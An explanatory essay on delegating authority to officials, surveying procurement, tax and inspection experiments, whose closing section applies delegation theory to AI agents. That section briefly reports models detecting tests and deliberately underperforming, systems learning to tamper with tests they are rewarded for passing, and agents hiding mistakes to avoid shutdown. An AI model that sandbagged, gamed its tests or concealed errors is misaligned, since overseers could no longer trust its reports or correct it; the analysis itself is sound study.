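To test these predictions, the researchers identified bad auditors by the share of each district's purchases that the auditor approved in June, using data from the year before autonomy began. Unspent budgets lapse when the fiscal year ends in June, so an auditor who holds up purchases until then has the most power over an officer. Where the share was below 22 per cent, autonomy made no difference to prices. Elsewhere it lowered them by about 13 per cent on average, and by 15 to 20 per cent at most. Performance pay, by contrast, lowered prices by about 6 per cent where auditors approved purchases promptly, and had no effect where they left 48 per cent or more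 until June.

This is weaker evidence than the average result. The lottery decided which officers got autonomy, but not which auditors they faced, so slow districts may differ from fast ones in other ways, and there were only 26 districts. The researchers thought of the comparison while talking to officers during the experiment, and they took the cut-offs of 22 and 48 per cent from the results. They did rule out some other explanations, such as officers in slow districts sending in their paperwork late. And, as the model would predict, autonomy shortened the longest delays only in the districts with slow auditors.

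Faster payment probably explains only part of the fall in prices. For it to explain the whole fall, vendors would have had to charge interest of 242 per cent a year for waiting six months, because the cash covered only a tenth of the average budget. This calculation leaves out any time the list of documents saved on other purchases. Officers with more autonomy also said they spent 16 per cent more time on procurement, which fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that autonomy increases initiative. Bandiera and colleagues estimate that the extra time explains about 62 per cent of the fall in prices under slow auditors.

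In the experiment, the effect of combining autonomy with performance pay fell between the effects of each alone. This doesn't fit the model, in which an officer with good motives and no auditor above him pays 100, so the combination should work at least as well as the better of the two.

The researchers also couldn't tell a corrupt auditor from a slow one, although the remedies differ. Hiring more staff might help an overworked auditor, but it won't stop a corrupt one from asking for bribes.

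A government could also leave the monitor in place and change his incentives. Erika Deserranno and colleagues (2025), in *The Allocation of Incentives in Multilayered Organizations*, tested this in a community health programme in Sierra Leone. A bonus for household visits went entirely to the health workers, entirely to their supervisors, or half to each. Splitting the bonus led to 61 per cent more visits than giving all of it to either group. But the supervisors mainly trained and advised the workers, so the result may not apply to an auditor who can block a purchase.

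### Prior approval compared with later audit

Officers in Punjab could spend their cash without prior approval, and for other purchases the experiment limited what the approval check could involve. Government auditors could still examine the cash purchases after the end of the year, under the same rules, so the experiment didn't test what happens without monitoring.

An auditor who has to approve a purchase can delay it even when it is honest, so an honest officer may have to pay him or do him a favour. Once the purchase is complete, the auditor has much less to threaten an honest officer with. Bandiera and colleagues therefore prefer later audits and suggest paying the auditors a share of the total savings.

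Later audits deter theft only if the likely penalty outweighs the gain, as with the East India Company's employees. The risk of losing a government job may well deter an officer who can take 1,000 rupees, but probably not one who can take a large part of the price of a bridge. The money may also be gone by the time of the audit. The result from Punjab therefore supports relaxing prior approval more strongly for small purchases than for large contracts.

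Governments may keep strict approval rules because they fear scandals. Bandiera and colleagues calculate that scandals would have to cost more than 10 million rupees (about $100,000) to justify the rules in their experiment. They checked whether autonomy had led to a few very high prices, and found that it lowered prices at the top of the price range too. But one year of buying stationery might not include the rare kind of fraud that a finance ministry worries about.

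### Tax collectors and chiefs in Kananga

The Punjab experiment changed the rules for purchases but not the officers who made them. In Kananga, a city of more than a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the provincial government tested whether to have different people collect the property tax. The province had previously raised only about 30 US cents per person per year in taxes. In 2018 it sent collectors door to door to ask for the property tax, which was about $2 a year for a house of mudbrick or similar material and $9 for a sturdier one.

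*Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which the government randomly assigned the city's 356 neighbourhoods to different kinds of tax collectors. Collectors from the tax ministry worked in some neighbourhoods, and city chiefs worked in others. City chiefs are respected residents whom the neighbourhood's elders choose, often for life, to settle disputes and organise repairs to roads and bridges. Both kinds of collector earned a bonus of about 30 per cent of what they handed in, so the experiment doesn't compare tax farming with salaried collection.

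When chiefs collected the tax, 9.5 per cent of owners paid, compared with 6.3 per cent when the ministry's collectors did, and revenue was 44 per cent higher. Both shares are low, but only 0.1 per cent paid in a few neighbourhoods where owners had to go to the ministry themselves. The additional payers under the chiefs all owned cheaper houses.

The chiefs also seem to have taken more bribes, although the survey evidence is mixed. A large survey two to four weeks after collection found no clear difference when people were asked directly about bribes. Other measures, including a smaller survey in 2019, showed an increase of 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Balán and colleagues suggest that people in the smaller survey may have trusted the interviewers more because they had met before. Nearly all the owners who bribed a collector did so instead of paying the tax. The most common bribe was 1,000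 Congolese francs, when the tax on a cheaper house was 3,000. A collector with a 30 per cent bonus would have earned 900 francs by collecting that tax honestly, so the bribe gained him 100 francs and saved the owner 2,000, at the treasury's expense.

In other respects, the chiefs followed the rules better than the ministry's collectors. They classified houses more accurately and more often exempted elderly and disabled owners, as the law requires. Residents' trust in the government did not fall. Balán and colleagues calculate that the government should prefer its own collectors only if it would give up $15 of revenue to prevent $1 of bribes.

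### Testing local information

The chiefs might have done better because they visited more houses, because they were more persuasive or because they knew whom to visit. Collectors first registered every property, then used the rest of the month for return visits, which reached fewer than half of households. The chiefs made no more return visits than the ministry's collectors.

During registration, all collectors had to go from house to house in order and ask everyone to pay. If the chiefs were more persuasive, they should have collected more at this stage, but they didn't. Few owners paid during registration, however, so this test could have missed a moderate difference.

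To test the value of local information, the government had ministry collectors in another group of neighbourhoods spend half a day with the chief after registration. The chief went through the register and rated each owner's ability and willingness to pay on a three-point scale. The collectors then made their return visits without him. Balán and colleagues found that the share of owners who paid was 2.2 to 2.4 percentage points higher than under ministry collectors who hadn't consulted a chief, which is roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the advantage chiefs had when they collected the tax themselves. Collectors also did better if their chief had scored well on a quiz about 12 randomly chosen residents, although this result is less certain.

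The ministry could have matched some of this by visiting everyone again, but after about 20 days in a neighbourhood its collectors cost more than they brought in, so knowing whom to visit was valuable.

The minister in the flood example faced a similar choice between asking the engineer for advice and letting him decide. In Kananga, advice brought most of the benefit of delegation, perhaps because the chiefs had little reason to mislead the collectors. If the ministry consulted the chiefs every year, residents might work out whose ratings had led the collector to visit them, and chiefs might start to protect their friends. Chiefs can evidently pass local knowledge to officials from outside the neighbourhood in half a day, but we can't tell from one campaign whether they would go on sharing it honestly.

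### Choosing whom to inspect

The Pollution Control Board in the Indian state of Gujarat can close a plant or cut off its utilities, but it has too few qualified inspectors to visit every plant and decides for itself where to send them. This discretion might lead to too few visits or let officials spare their friends, which is one argument for replacing it with fixed rules.

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by a research network that runs such experiments, describes a test with 960 highly polluting plants. The board continued to inspect 479 of them as before. The other 481 were also due for an inspection in the first quarter and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The board could not choose which of these plants received the additional visits.

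Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that plants complied only slightly better when the number of inspections more than doubled. They reject a lack of sanctions as the explanation. The more likely reason is that the extra inspections, which were assigned at random, found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the pollution board in Gujarat reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have, although the board had poor information about pollution. Even poor information can make inspections this much more effective. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the board punishes only those. Ten random inspections will find one of them on average. An inspector who picks ten plants himself and finds three extreme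 polluters has found three times as many, even though he guessed wrong seven times.

The researchers didn't measure this ratio directly, because they added random inspections without removing the board's own. They calculated it with a model of how the board picks plants and how plants respond, so the result depends on that model. In an earlier draft of the Punjab paper, Bandiera and colleagues (2019) point out that the researchers in Gujarat effectively acted as the principal, since they supplied the list of plants. The experiment is therefore better evidence on the value of inspectors' knowledge than on how an agency should divide authority between its own levels.

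*Information Technology and Government Decentralization* (Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan, Nicholas Li and Laura Schechter, 2021) tests what supervisors in Paraguay's agriculture ministry know about their own staff. The ministry was giving mobile phones that recorded location to the advisers who visit farmers, so that supervisors could check where they had been. The researchers asked each supervisor which advisers should have priority, and a lottery then decided who got a phone. They compared the effect of a phone on the advisers supervisors had picked with its effect on the rest, and found that supervisors tended to pick those whose work would improve most under monitoring.

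The value of the supervisors' knowledge depends on how many phones there are. Suppose there are 100 advisers. A phone leads each of the 50 whom supervisors would pick to make 15 more farm visits a year, and each of the other 50 to make 5 more. If the ministry has 50 phones, letting supervisors choose who gets them produces 750 more visits, compared with 500 on average if it hands them out at random. If it has 100 phones, every adviser gets one and the supervisors' knowledge makes no difference. Dal Bó and colleagues also found that delegating the choice helps less when the ministry can predict from its own data who will respond.

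### Limits of the experiments

Punjab's officers had additional autonomy for one fiscal year, and collectors in Kananga worked in each neighbourhood for a month. Both periods were too short to change who applies for the job. VoxDev suggests that greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to procurement, though auditing might deter people who want to abuse their power. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials acquire expertise because they expect more discretion later in their careers, which a one-year experiment can't test either. Researchers can sometimes study longer-term effects by returning to an earlier random assignment. Bergeron, Kabue Ngindu and colleagues used the 2018 assignment of chiefs to study how chiefs later distributed money from a government cash transfer programme, in *Does Collecting Taxes Erode the Accountability of Informal Leaders?*

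Researchers also tend to do part of the monitoring themselves, which can make a policy look better than it would be in ordinary use. Bandiera and colleagues cite incentive contracts for teachers in Kenya, which worked when an international charity ran them but failed when the government did. In Punjab, the government also intended to release budgets to the autonomy group on time but did not manage to.

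These experiments require a government that agrees to them and can carry them out, and such governments are probably more interested in reform than most. Even in Punjab, where participation was mandatory, 101 of the 688 selected offices did not take part. The experiments also provide the least evidence about places where the state is weakest. The one in Kananga, for example, left out the part of the city where fighting had been worst in 2017, because the government thought it impossible to collect taxes there.

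The stakes were also small. A procurement officer who wasted all his cash would have cost the province $1,000, and most property owners in Kananga owed $2 in tax. Neither the procurement officers nor the tax collectors could use their discretion to start a war or overthrow the government, so these results provide little evidence about how much authority to give a general.

Nobody has run such an experiment on an army at war. A commander would have to choose at random which battalions could pick their own routes, and few would accept that while lives depended on the result. A researcher would also need almost 400 comparable attacks under each system of command to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent.

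## Procurement data and surveys of present-day agencies

Few governments would assign discretion by lottery, as Punjab's did, but many have procurement rules that allow a similar comparison. An official may choose which firms to invite for contracts below a certain value, but must hold an open auction or follow some other long procedure for contracts above it. Purchases just below and just above the threshold should otherwise be similar, so if prices jump there, the difference in discretion is the likely cause.

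This comparison can mislead because officials estimate a contract's value themselves before choosing a procedure. An official who wants discretion can record an estimate of 24.9 million instead of 26 million. When many officials do this, contracts pile up just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching.

Suppose there are 100 purchases on each side of the threshold, and corrupt offices make 20 of each hundred. Corrupt offices pay 100 for an item under any procedure and honest ones pay 90, so the average is 92 on both sides. Now the corrupt offices above the threshold lower their estimates to get below it, where they have discretion. The average below rises to 93.3 and the average above falls to 90. Discretion appears to raise prices by more than 3, although it hasn't changed what anyone pays. If the most competent offices were the most eager for discretion, it would appear to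 lower prices instead.

### Hungary

In 2011 Hungary's parliament let agencies skip the open auction for goods and services worth less than 25 million forints, then about $90,000, as long as they invited at least three firms. *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2017) studied about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014. The share that agencies awarded by invitation rose from about 3.5 per cent before the reform to more than half afterwards, and there was a large spike in the number of contracts valued just below 25 million forints.

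Szucs found that the price, as a share of the agency's own estimate, was about 6 per cent higher just below the threshold. Only about two thirds of contracts changed procedure at the threshold, so the implied difference for those contracts is 0.06/0.66, or about 9 per cent.

To correct for bunching, he looked at how open auctions changed after the reform. Offices that wanted discretion could now avoid open auctions for purchases below the threshold, but could do so less easily for purchases well above it. If results improve in the open auctions that remain below the threshold, the offices that stopped using them must have been the worse ones.

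| Effect of awarding by invitation | Simple comparison at the threshold | Corrected for sorting | Full model of officials' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price relative to estimate | +9% | +8% | +6% |
| Productivity of the winning firm | −32% | −12% | −10% |

Most of the price difference remains after the correction, but about two thirds of the productivity difference comes from the kind of office that sought discretion. The price measure is also distorted because it divides the price paid by the office's own estimate, which the office can lower to qualify for the easier procedure. If a supplier charges 24 for something the office would honestly have estimated at 27, the ratio is 0.89. If the office writes down 25 instead, the ratio rises to 0.96, although the office has paid nothing extra. The correction may not remove all of this distortion.

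The evidence of favouritism is more direct. For the 500 firms that sold most to the government, Szucs and his colleagues checked whether owners, managers or board members had links to political parties. The spike below the threshold was larger for contracts on which a firm linked to the governing party bid. It was also larger for types of goods that such firms often sell, so connected firms' preference for invitations can't be the whole explanation. In the uncorrected comparison, connected bidders were 28 percentage points more likely to win when the agency chose whom to invite. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), the published version, again found higher prices, less productive winners and a benefit to connected firms.

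In Szucs's 2017 simulations, the best threshold for allowing discretion is around 6 million forints, so he doesn't conclude that Hungary should abolish the threshold. A corrupt office that wants discretion has to keep its contract below the threshold, so a low one limits how much public money goes into the worst contracts. If the threshold is above about 15 million, the harm from extra discretion outweighs this benefit.

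### Italy

In Italy, officials have been able to restrict auctions for public works to invited bidders more easily when the contract is worth less than €300,000. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, found that this discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeated contracts from the same buyer. The outcomes they could observe were no worse, and may have been better.

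Repeat wins could mean that an official is helping a friend or returning to a builder who did good work. In a 2016 summary for VoxEU, the three economists favoured the second explanation because repeat winners finished their work faster. Discretion had no effect on the winning discount or on renegotiation. In a smaller sample closer to the threshold, discretion reduced the time the works took and led buyers to choose larger firms.

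They left out road works, where they found bunching. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also removes the officials who were manipulating contract values, whom a finance ministry would worry about most. They returned to these officials in a 2022 paper with a fourth author, Lotti, using data on about 10,000 administrations between 2000 and 2005. Contract values bunched heavily below thresholds of €200,000 and €300,000 in ministries and the road authority, whose heads the government appoints, but not in municipalities and provinces, whose heads face elections.

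Surprisingly, the manipulated contracts took less time to complete, had lower delays and cost overruns, and went to firms that were less likely to be in financial trouble. The results on price were mixed. The four economists admit that their findings are compatible with officials taking bribes and still picking good builders.

In Italy, *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2018) found that more discretion led agencies to award more contracts to firms with a local politician among their administrators or shareholders, and to less productive firms. Lower-quality agencies accounted for most of this. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) used confidential police and court data on Italian firms and officials under investigation for corruption. It found that a large increase in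 discretionary procedures in the 2000s led to only a minimal increase in contracts won by suspect firms.

### The United States

Until fiscal year 2011, American federal officials could use informal quotations for purchases of up to $100,000. The limit, set by Congress, then rose to $150,000. For larger purchases, an official usually had to write an evaluation plan, have a team score the proposals and negotiate with the best bidders, any of whom might formally protest.

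Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found a spike of contracts just below $100,000, which moved to $150,000 when the limit rose. Some offices had evidently been buying less, or not buying at all, to avoid the procedure required above the limit. Splitting orders, for instance by turning one of $120,000 into two of $100,000 and $20,000, does not seem to explain the spike, which was just as large among offices that bought only once a year from a given firm. Less splitting would also have reduced the number of contracts when the limit rose, but Carril estimates that the number increased by more than 4,000 a year, with an extra $546 million in spending.

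Contracts under the full rules had more modifications, overruns, delays and terminations. Carril uses a model to infer from this that officials who share their agency's aims handle at least 82 per cent of transactions. In the model, complying with the rules costs an average of $12,800 per contract, and the best threshold for applying the full rules is $345,000.

A threshold makes sense because of the compliance cost. If the rules saved 5 per cent of a contract's value, the savings would exceed that cost only on contracts above $256,000. If they saved 10 per cent, the figure would be $128,000.

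The 82 per cent figure is less certain than it looks, because nobody observed the officials' motives and Carril's measures of quality mostly cover what happens after the contract is signed. If an official overpays a friend by a fifth at the outset, the friend has little reason to ask for more later, so the contract would look like a success. Rules against overpaying could therefore do more good than these measures show.

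### Autonomy for India's state firms

Since 1997 the Indian government has let some of the companies it owns make larger investments and set up joint ventures without a ministry's approval. To qualify, a company normally needs several profitable years in a row. *The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes* (Namrata Kala, 2024) compared companies before and after they gained this autonomy with others that had not. The companies that gained autonomy invested more and produced more value added.

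The entry condition could bias the comparison in either direction. A company that was already improving might have kept improving without autonomy, in which case the comparison would overstate the benefit of autonomy. One that qualified through a lucky run would probably have slipped back, in which case the comparison would understate it. Checking that the two groups were on similar paths beforehand helps with both problems but may not remove them.

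Kala's result also applies only to companies that had shown they could make money. A loss-making company with the same freedom might have invested as much and wasted the money. This is a reason for a government to keep the profitability condition, which works like promotion to a post with more discretion.

### What separates the good cases from the bad

The findings conflict partly because the economists studied different kinds of purchases. Szucs excluded construction, while Coviello and his colleagues studied only construction. A builder can cut corners in ways that no contract foresees, so officials benefit greatly from being able to reward a reliable one with more work. A supplier of printer paper has much less room to cut corners. The economists also measured different outcomes: prices and productivity in Hungary, speed and repeat business in Italy, and problems after signing in the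 United States. Discretion could raise prices and improve performance at the same time.

Contract value probably matters too. Castro Mendez, Yarygina and Villalba Ortega, in *Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization Efficiency and Rent Seeking*, studied Chile's looser rules during the Covid-19 pandemic. Discretion sped up purchasing for contracts of all sizes but raised unit prices only in larger ones, perhaps because a favour on a small contract isn't worth the risk. Contract value can't be the whole explanation, since Hungary's threshold was slightly below America's and well below Italy's.

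The quality of the officials most likely explains the rest. Baltrunaite and colleagues found the harm concentrated in weak agencies within a single country, where the law was the same for everyone. *Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (Erica Bosio and colleagues, 2022) compared 187 countries and found that stricter procurement laws went with better results only where the public sector had low capacity. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) found that limits on discretion lowered prices in the Czech Republic, which is not a weak state by world standards, so a country's average capacity may be a poor guide to the capacity of the offices that do the buying.

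Punjab fits the pattern less well, since officers there paid lower prices when they had more autonomy. But autonomy in Punjab freed them from an auditor who could hold up payment, while in Hungary it freed officials from competition among bidders. Competitive bidding leaves less room for bribery than an auditor's approval does, though the official running an auction can still ask for a bribe. The effect of removing a check depends on how well it was working.

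### Surveys in Nigeria and Ghana

Procurement thresholds cover only one kind of decision. To study how agencies manage their staff, Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger (2018) surveyed officials in 63 Nigerian government organisations for *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*. They matched the answers to engineers' assessments of about 4,700 projects, such as boreholes and buildings.

The survey measured autonomy, meaning how much say officials had over policy and their own work. It also measured incentives and monitoring, meaning whether managers tracked and rewarded performance. Organisations one standard deviation above average on autonomy completed 18 per cent more of their projects, while those one standard deviation above average on incentives and monitoring completed 14 per cent fewer.

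Monitoring did harm, though economists would expect it to help at least a little. Rasul and Rogger think this was partly because officials had several tasks and the incentives covered the wrong ones. The tax collector who stops keeping his register when the treasury pays him a commission is a similar case. Managers' assessments were also subjective, so officials could gain by pleasing the manager instead of finishing the borehole.

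*Management, Organizational Performance, and Task Clarity* (2021), by Rasul, Rogger and Martin Williams, is a similar study of more than 3,600 tasks in 45 organisations in Ghana. Autonomy again went with better results and incentives with worse ones. The study also found that incentives and monitoring did less harm when a task was well defined in advance, and that autonomy did more good when others could easily tell afterwards whether the task was complete. For example, tracking an official's progress does little harm if his task is to buy twenty computers, but if he has to develop a housing policy, he may produce whatever documents the tracking system counts.

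#### Reverse causation

These findings are all correlations, and success could lead to autonomy rather than result from it. Suppose that 30 organisations have good staff and complete 70 per cent of their projects, while 30 others have poor staff and complete 40 per cent, however ministers manage them. Ministers give autonomy to 24 of the good organisations and six of the poor ones, and closely monitor the rest. The autonomous organisations will then complete 64 per cent of their projects on average, and the closely monitored ones 46 per cent, even though autonomy has no effect on completion.

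Rasul and Rogger compared similar projects and adjusted for differences between organisations, but nobody can fully measure the quality of an organisation's staff. Officials may also describe their managers more favourably when work has gone well. The same pattern in two countries makes a coincidence less likely, but ministers in both may well interfere more with failing organisations. The Ghana results on clarity are harder to explain this way. If ministers monitor weak organisations more, there is no obvious reason for the correlation to be worse for vague tasks than for clear ones, unless weak organisations also struggle more with vague tasks.

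### Testing Fukuyama's hypothesis

To test whether the best level of autonomy rises with capacity, researchers need separate measures of autonomy, capacity and results, and few have had all three.

Araral, Pelizzo and colleagues (2015), in *Capacity and Autonomy*, explored the hypothesis in 27 Asian countries with the World Bank's governance indicators, and say they have "barely scratched the surface". They used the same scores, for government effectiveness and control of corruption, to represent both capacity and autonomy, so no country can appear in the data as having capable officials and little autonomy, which is the case that matters most. The effectiveness score also combines the quality of public services with the civil service's insulation from politics, so it includes the result the hypothesis is supposed to predict.

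Their comparison of China and India is more informative than the scores, although it doesn't clearly favour autonomy. They attribute much of China's growth to a system of targets. If the central government wants 9 per cent growth, the provinces aim for 10 and the counties for 11, and officials' promotion depends on meeting the target. Local officials can decide how to meet it, but not whether growth should be the goal. These officials also report their own results and, predictably, inflate them.

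*Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021* (Bednar 2023) uses 190 million personnel records to score 261 American agencies on their staff's ability to make policy. The score combines education, length of service, salary, the number of employees in policymaking jobs and their share of the workforce. Agencies with more legal independence scored higher, by over a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of independence.

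Devins and Lewis (2023) had found no such difference using a survey that asked federal executives how skilled each agency's workforce was. Bednar points out that such answers reflect reputation and recent news. But his score may favour independent agencies for reasons unrelated to skill. Several financial regulators can pay more than the standard federal scale, and a regulatory commission has a larger share of policymakers than an agency that guards prisons. He adjusted for each agency's policy area, which partly corrects for this. His study suggests that autonomy and capacity go together, but it doesn't test whether capable agencies make better use of autonomy.

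Bosio and colleagues come closest to testing Fukuyama's prediction, because they measured rules, capacity and results separately. They found that the effect of stricter rules reverses as capacity rises, as he predicts. Their result also counts against Huber and McCarty's model, in which tighter laws make weak administrations comply less. However, countries with strict laws and weak administrations differ from others in many ways, so the laws may not explain their results. The surveys from Nigeria and Ghana also suggest that even fairly weak administrations can benefit from more autonomy. Perhaps a weak administration needs firm rules about whom it pays but less managerial supervision of technical work, such as digging wells.

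#### Measuring autonomy

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things when they measure autonomy. Fukuyama counts the mandates an agency receives. Bednar looks at whether the president can remove its leaders or review its proposals. In a 2017 study of Brazil, Katherine Bersch, Sérgio Praça and Matthew Taylor counted how many of an agency's appointees belonged to political parties, and found more corruption in agencies that combined low capacity with party dominance. Their measure doesn't capture procedural limits, since an agency with no party appointees may still need several approvals for a small purchase.

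Written rules can also differ from practice. Italian law set the same thresholds for ministries and municipalities, but ministries gained extra discretion by understating the value of their contracts. Surveys of officials measure practice more directly, but an official who has never wanted to do anything unusual may say he has plenty of freedom even if he has little.

### Officials who believe in the job

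The political scientist John DiIulio thinks that principal-agent models leave out the main reason good agencies work. In *Principled Agents* (1994), a study of the American federal prison service, he argued that officials often work hard because of norms and loyalty to colleagues, even when nobody could tell if they didn't. Such officials in effect monitor themselves, as Fukuyama summarises the argument in *The American Interest*. This would motivate people whose individual contribution nobody can measure, which incentives can't do.

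Dan Honig argues against tight control. For *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), he compared more than 14,000 aid projects by nine development agencies. Agencies that gave their field staff less discretion did worse, relative to the others, in countries where conditions were hard to predict. The success ratings came largely from the agencies themselves. In *Mission Driven Bureaucrats* (2024), he argued that managing for compliance also changes who works for the state, because it most frustrates the people who care most about the mission, and they leave.

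Suppose that motivated officials produce 10 when left alone and 7 under tight control, while unmotivated ones produce 4 and 6. In an agency where 60 per cent are motivated, average output is 7.6 without controls and 6.6 with them. If the agency imposes controls and enough motivated people leave to bring their share down to 20 per cent, output falls to 6.2. If a new manager then lifts the controls, output falls again, to 5.2. He will conclude that his staff need supervision, which is true of the current staff, but only because the controls drove out many of the motivated officials.

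This is a serious problem for short experiments and surveys, which treat the workforce as fixed. It also means that lifting controls may work only if the agency also recruits different people and waits for its workforce to change.

Agency theorists can reply that their theory allows for motivated officials. In a 2005 paper, Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak showed that an organisation can rely less on bonuses when it hires people who share its mission. In the flood example, such people have a small b. Gailmard and Patty's zealots likewise become experts because they care about policy. On this view, motivation is something an employer can select for, and DiIulio's prison officers are well-chosen and well-trained agents.

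The reply seems right in theory, but it concedes Honig's practical point that controls affect which people work for an agency. DiIulio and Honig say less about officials whose mission differs from their government's, such as the Kwantung Army's officers, who were highly motivated and monitored themselves very well. Commitment to a mission is a reason to delegate only if the principal shares that mission or can accept it.

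### The American dispute over job protection

The United States is now in a legal dispute over whether officials' commitment serves the elected government or obstructs it. In January 2025 President Trump revived a plan from the end of his first term to reclassify career officials whose jobs influence policy. Officials in the new category, Schedule Policy/Career, lose most of their rights to contest a dismissal. The Office of Personnel Management estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 people, or 2 per cent of the federal civilian workforce.

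Supporters argue that voters elect a president to change policy, and that he can't do so through officials who may stall and are very hard to remove. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated in 2015 that dismissing a permanent employee for poor performance takes six months to a year, and sometimes longer. The new rules forbid patronage and loyalty tests.

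Opponents, including the federal employees' unions, answer that such a ban means little if an official can't appeal to anyone outside the agency that dismissed him. They expect officials to stop giving unwelcome advice and experienced people to leave. Something like this happened when the first Trump administration announced in 2019 that it would move the Bureau of Land Management's headquarters from Washington to a small city in Colorado. Bednar reports that the headquarters lost 34 per cent of its employees with more than 25 years' experience.

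Gailmard and Patty's model partly supports both sides. Secure jobs lead officials to learn their field, but only those with an agenda of their own make the effort. A president who trusts his officials more may also let them decide more. In the flood example, the minister's loss is 0.09 with an expert who has a bias of 0.3 and makes no errors. It is 0.10 with a loyal replacement who has a bias of 0.1 and an error of 0.3. Replacing the expert leaves her slightly worse off, and she would lose much more if the replacement were less competent. American evidence from the 19th century leans towards protecting officials' jobs, at least for delivering mail, but those clerks didn't shape policy.

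Some reformers care more about giving officials authority than about making them easier to dismiss. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Competent Bureaucracy* (2026) argues that someone must be in charge of each programme, have the power to act and be personally responsible for failure. Its example is the $7.5 billion that Congress provided in 2021 for electric-vehicle chargers, which had produced only about 200 charging ports by November 2024. Making dismissal easier would not by itself have fixed this, because many offices and outside partners each had some authority over the money.

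The personnel agency issued its final rule in February 2026, effective in March. The rule created the category but left the president to decide which positions to move into it, and unions and other groups have challenged the policy in court. A separate case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerns the commissions that Bednar found most capable. In December 2025 the Supreme Court heard arguments on whether the president may remove their members without cause, which a 1935 precedent had forbidden.

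Researchers will find it hard to measure how the new category affects performance. The federal civilian workforce shrank by about a tenth in 2025, mostly through resignations and retirements that the government encouraged, so any later change in an agency's results could come from having fewer employees as easily as from employees having less job security.

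## How the models change when the agent is an AI system

The American dispute over job protection is about how officials will behave if they are easier to fire. Governments have mostly influenced officials through salaries, the hope of promotion and the fear of losing a career. None of these apply to an AI agent, so parts of the theory of delegation need changing before they fit AI systems.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework that draws heavily on research on human organisations. Under its definition, a principal who delegates splits up a task, transfers authority and responsibility, sets limits, makes her intent clear and needs some basis for trust. Most of this would have been familiar to a Prussian general, but he could also promote his officers or end their careers.

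### From officials to AI agents

The hidden-action problem changes the most. A general can't see whether his lieutenant attacked, but software can record every command an AI agent runs and every message it sends. Someone still has to judge that record. Suppose an AI agent decides 1,000 permit applications a day and an official needs 15 minutes to read the log of one decision. He can read 32 logs in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take 32 officials. If ten decisions a day are wrong, one official working alone will come across a wrong one about every three days.

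The effort needed to judge work depends on what Tomašev and colleagues call verifiability. A computer can easily check a formal proof, but open-ended research requires either laborious review or a lot of trust.

Hidden information remains a problem even when an AI agent's actions are logged. The log may show that the agent rejected an application after reading 400 pages, but not whether the rejection was right. The agent's written reasons may help, though they may not match what led to the decision.

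Selection becomes easier in one respect, because a ministry can run an AI agent through a thousand simulated cases before using it, which it can't do with a tax collector. Copies of a system are identical, so the ministry can learn about all of them by testing one, but they also share any faults. If each of 100 officials has an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious fault, about two of them will have it, and the ministry can probably cope. With 100 copies of one system, there is a 2 per cent chance that all of them have it. Testing helps only if the system behaves the same way at work, and Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models detected tests or deliberately underperformed in them.

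For an AI system, the closest equivalent to pay is the reward in training, a score that the developer uses to make some behaviour more likely. The reward shapes the system's behaviour before it is put to use, and a system in use normally earns nothing for doing well. A developer can make the same mistake as the treasury that ruined its land register by paying its collector a commission. If the developer rewards a system whenever its program passes a set of tests, the system may learn to tamper with the tests. Because the system learned this behaviour in training, the developer has to retrain it, whereas the treasury can cancel the commission.

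A user can dismiss an AI agent quickly by switching it off, without an appeal or a pension. But for the Admiralty and the East India Company, the threat of dismissal mattered more than dismissal itself. That threat has no effect on a system that behaves the same whether or not anyone will switch it off. A system that does respond to the threat may hide its mistakes. If all the copies share a fault, a ministry has to dismiss them all at once, which may be impossible if it no longer employs people who can do the work.

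In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who checks more discourages her agent from looking for good projects. Audits lose this disadvantage if an AI agent works just as hard when she is likely to overrule it, and she can then keep checking until further checks aren't worth the effort. The auditor is probably the weak point. A ministry short of staff will be tempted to have a second AI system read the logs. If the first makes ten errors, a copy of it might miss eight because it misreads the same documents in the same way, while an auditor with a different background might miss two.

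### Developer, deployer and user

An AI agent usually has at least three principals: the developer who trained it, the organisation that deploys it and the user who gives it a task. Suppose a taxpayer asks a tax ministry's AI assistant how much she owes. She wants to hear about every deduction, the ministry may care more about revenue, and the developer wants to avoid a scandal.

An organisation that uses an AI system can rewrite its instructions to the system, and a user can rephrase her question, but neither can undo the developer's training. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this arrangement "stacked delegation". In most of the standard models, by contrast, a principal who dislikes how her agent decides can change his incentives or rules herself.

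Park tested four models on 20 choices between two options, about matters such as physical safety, honesty and autonomy. Two of the models were Meta's Llama before and after the training that developers use to instil values. After that training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least about as rigid. In a separate ranking task, the training changed whose interests Llama put first but did not make it neutral. Only the Llama comparison isolates the effect of this training, because outsiders can't see the commercial models before it.

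Rigid limits on an agent can be useful. The public is better off because a minister can't lawfully order her officials to fabricate evidence. The limits a developer trains into a model may serve the same purpose, but people outside the company have little say over them, whereas voters can change the law.

### When the bias is uncertain

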